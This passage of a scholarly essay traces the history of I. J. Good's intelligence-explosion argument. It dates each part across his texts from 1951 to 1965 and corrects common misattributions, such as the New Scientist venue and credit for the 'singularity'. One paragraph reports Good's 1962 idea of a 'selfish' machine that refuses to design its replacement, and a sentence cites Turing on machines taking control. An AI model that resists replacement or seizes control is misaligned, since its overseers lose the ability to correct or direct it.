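4. People educate this machine, teach it how it works and ask it to design a larger and far more economical one.

At that stage, Good writes, "there would unquestionably be an explosive development in science", and a note defines "explosive" as "far faster than has ever occurred before in any science". The word "unquestionably", which Yudkowsky commented on in the 1965 passage, was already in the 1962 version, where it described progress in science rather than intelligence. Good became more cautious about cost. In 1962 he added only a small percentage to get from an ordinary baby to a baby Newton. By 1965 this had become "double the cost", though the later machine also had to meet a higher standard.

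The 1962 chapter also includes an early version of the machine that refuses to design its replacement. Good calls the machine "selfish" and proposes letting it improve itself by becoming larger. He mentions a science-fiction story in the 1965 paper but not in the chapter, so he may have thought of the difficulty himself and found the story later, or he may have left out the source the first time.

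If machine intelligence turned out to have a ceiling, Good expected any explosive development to come mainly from "specially bred men and women". He suggested that these geniuses might then find a way to remove the machines' ceiling. Good's writings therefore contain an idea loosely similar to Yudkowsky's example of people who use improved minds to design better improvements, though it does not appear in the passage.

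A writer can use the following dates for the separate parts of the argument.

| Part of the argument | First of the four texts to contain it |
|---|---|
| A machine that programs itself will probably pass the human level | 1951 |
| A good enough machine designs a better one, and an "explosion" follows | 1959 |
| People no longer need to work | 1959 |
| The outcome for people depends on what the machines aim at | 1959 |
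| The explosion is "unquestionable" | 1962 |
| A machine may refuse to design its replacement | 1962 |
| The phrase "intelligence explosion" | 1965 |
| The "last invention" claim and the docility condition | 1965 |

The dates in the last two rows could be a couple of years too late, since Good may have used the phrases earlier in his talks or in the 1963 draft. But the printed texts alone show that a writer who says Good first stated the idea in 1965 is at least six years late. Toon makes this mistake when he says that Good "originated the idea of an 'intelligence explosion'" in the 1965 paper. Judging by the four texts, he would have been right if he had said this only of the phrase. In the extract from *Superintelligence* on Bookmate, an online reading service, Bostrom is more cautious about whether Good was first, but he too relies on the 1965 passage, although the 1959 report would have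 made his case stronger.

Other writers had the date right by 2012. Muehlhauser's *AI Risk & Opportunity* (2012) lists the intelligence explosion under 1959 in a timeline of early ideas and adds that Good used the phrase later. Muehlhauser and Salamon cite Good's work from 1959, 1965, 1970 and 1982.

Muehlhauser's timeline also separates Good's idea from Turing's. Under 1951 it lists Turing's expectation that thinking machines "would not take long to outstrip our feeble powers" and would at some stage take control. Wilks names both Turing and Good as early sources for the idea of artificial superintelligence, and quotes Turing on "this new danger". So Good was not the first to warn that machines might overtake people. He has a claim to priority only for the narrower idea of machines that design better machines until the process runs away, and only outside fiction, as he himself implied in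 sentence 4.

### The paper that New Scientist didn't publish

The University of Cambridge article about a centre for studying extinction risks names the wrong publication. It opens by saying that in 1965 Good "sat down and wrote a paper for New Scientist", but gives the title of his paper in *Advances in Computers*. The year is also wrong if it refers to the writing, because Good had finished by May 1964.

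Good did publish an article in *New Scientist* in 1965, "Logic of Man and Machine". Toon mentions it and then discusses the longer paper as a separate work. The two have the same author and year and nearly the same subject, so the Cambridge writer probably attached the magazine's name to the wrong title.

The rest of the Cambridge article supports this explanation. Everything it reports about Good's argument is in the longer paper, including the opening claim about survival. The writer says that somebody would build the machine, that it would be the last invention and that it would lead to an intelligence explosion. Good makes these points in the same order in his forecast on page 78, but on page 33 he puts the explosion before the last invention. The writer had therefore probably seen the forecast sentence, in the paper or in an extract, and took only the name of the magazine from elsewhere.

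A mix-up is the more likely explanation, although the Cambridge article cites no source that would prove it. The writer may instead have assumed that such a popular idea first appeared in a popular magazine, but then it would be a remarkable coincidence that the magazine they picked did publish Good on intelligent machines that year.

At least four other web pages contain the sentence, and all four took it from the university:

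- The new centre's own website carries the University of Cambridge article.
- The Cambridge Network, a local membership organisation, also reposted the University of Cambridge text.
- Afflictor quotes the opening and names the university as its source.
- Innovation Toronto's *With so much at stake, we need to do a better job* uses the same opening under a different headline.

The mistake on these five pages was made once, in an article that the other four copied. Someone checking the venue with a web search could find all five in agreement and take them for independent evidence. The copy on the centre's website is especially persuasive, because readers would expect specialists in the subject to know where Good's paper appeared.

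The paper's length alone makes the mistake clear. A weekly magazine would be very unlikely to print 58 pages with a mathematical appendix and more than a hundred references.

### Credit for the singularity

Some writers credit Good with the technological singularity. Awret wrote that Good predicted one. History of Information's *Irving John Good Originates the Concept of the Technological Singularity* goes further, saying that the 1965 paper "originated the concept later known as" the singularity. It gives the correct publication and Oxford post, but ends the "last invention" sentence with a full stop after "make". Awret was responding to Chalmers's paper, so he wrote in 2010 or later. The History of Information page is undated, so it is unclear which came first.

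The word "singularity" is not Good's. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge credits it to von Neumann, who died in 1957, before Good gave the lecture on which his IBM report was based.

Whether Good originated the concept of the singularity depends on what a writer means by it. If it means a runaway in which machines design better machines, Good has a strong claim, though it dates from 1959. If it means a point beyond which ordinary human affairs cannot continue, von Neumann described it earlier. A writer who means that nobody can predict what happens after superhuman minds arrive should credit Vinge, because Good makes no such argument in the passage. The History of Information headline would be fair under the first meaning if it gave a different year.

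Vinge's essay is a likely cause of the confusion, although he did nothing wrong. A reader who copies Good's paragraph from an essay with "singularity" in its title can easily assume that Good was defining the term. Kurzweil's epigraph could mislead readers in the same way.

### Whose words are they?

Readers may also mistake Good's words for Bostrom's. In the Bookmate extract, Bostrom names Good in the sentence before the quotation, but the quoted lines do not include Good's name. Somebody who copies only those lines from the book might therefore credit them to Bostrom, through no fault of his.

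A paraphrase is harder to attribute. Suppose a modern philosopher says in a lecture that superintelligence is the last invention humanity will need to make. Anyone who quotes that sentence should name the philosopher, but a writer who wants to say who thought of the claim should name Good. It would also be wrong to print the philosopher's sentence in quotation marks and attribute it to "I. J. Good, 1965". The wording usually shows whether a quotation is Good's, since he wrote "man" and "need ever make".

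Readers could easily credit Good with one paragraph he did not write. The organism.earth page for his paper begins with this paragraph, which looks like his abstract. ScienceDirect has the same paragraph under the heading "Publisher Summary", but organism.earth prints it without the heading, and Stafforini's bibliography gives it as the abstract. Good's printed paper has no abstract and goes straight from the list of contents to the Introduction.

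Whoever wrote the summary assembled it from Good's own sentences, so it is hard to recognise as somebody else's work. It starts with the definition and the step to better machines, from Section 2. It then goes back to the Introduction for the need to understand the brain, forward to the Conclusions for the subassembly theory, and back and forth once more. The writer also made small changes to the wording. For example, Good wrote that meaning and memory "both will need embodiment", but the summary has "both needs embodiment".

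The splice also changes what the paper appears to argue. After mentioning the machine that could design better machines, the summary goes straight to the brain, omitting the intelligence explosion, the last invention and the problem of control. The summary fairly describes most of the paper's contents, but a reader who takes it for Good's abstract will think he considered the explosion too minor to mention.

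### Good before Virginia

Boys Who Cried AI lists Good as "Statistician, Virginia Polytechnic Institute" in its entry for the 1965 forecast, but he did not arrive in Virginia until July 1967, according to the extract from Barrat's book on Gizmodo. The first page of his paper places him at Trinity College, Oxford, and at the Atlas Computer Laboratory in Chilton, Berkshire. The title page of the 1959 report lists his employer as the Royal Naval Scientific Service.

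The label is reasonable for Good's career as a whole, since he spent his last four decades in Virginia, but it is misleading about where he was when he made the forecast. The compiler probably took the affiliation from a biography. Virginia Tech's record of the reprint could cause the same mistake, because it combines the title of the 1965 paper with the name of the university's statistics department.

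The paper does have a different American connection, since Good thanks Mrs Euthie Anthony "of IDA" for typing it. IDA is presumably the Institute for Defense Analyses, an American research organisation, so he may have prepared at least part of the text while working in the United States. The affiliation on a title page shows where an author was based at publication, not necessarily where he wrote the paper.

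### A model citation

A full citation identifies the volume as well as the year, and gives the page of the passage separately:

> Good, I. J. (1965). "Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine". In F. L. Alt and M. Rubinoff (eds), *Advances in Computers*, volume 6, pp. 31–88. New York: Academic Press. The passage is on p. 33.

A writer who discusses the history of the idea should also cite the 1959 report, and one who uses the forecast should cite page 78. Anyone who worked from Bradbury's transcription should say so, because it contains errors that are not in the printed paper.

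Writers would have avoided most of the mistakes by checking page 31, which gives Good's affiliations and the dates of his drafts, and page 33, which has the passage and its references.

| Mistake | Check that would have caught it |
|---|---|
| Dating the idea to 1965 | Look up the three references at the end of sentence 2 |
| Citing the paper as 1964 | Look for it in the volume with that date |
| Counting a 1965 paper and a 1966 paper | Compare the volume and page numbers |
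| Placing it in *New Scientist* | Find the title in the magazine, or notice the page range |
| Giving Good the word "singularity" | Look for the word in the passage |
| Giving Good's sentence to Bostrom | Read the sentence that introduces the quotation |
| Quoting the publisher's summary as Good's abstract | Look for an abstract on the printed first page |
| Placing Good in Virginia in 1965 | Read the affiliation under his name |
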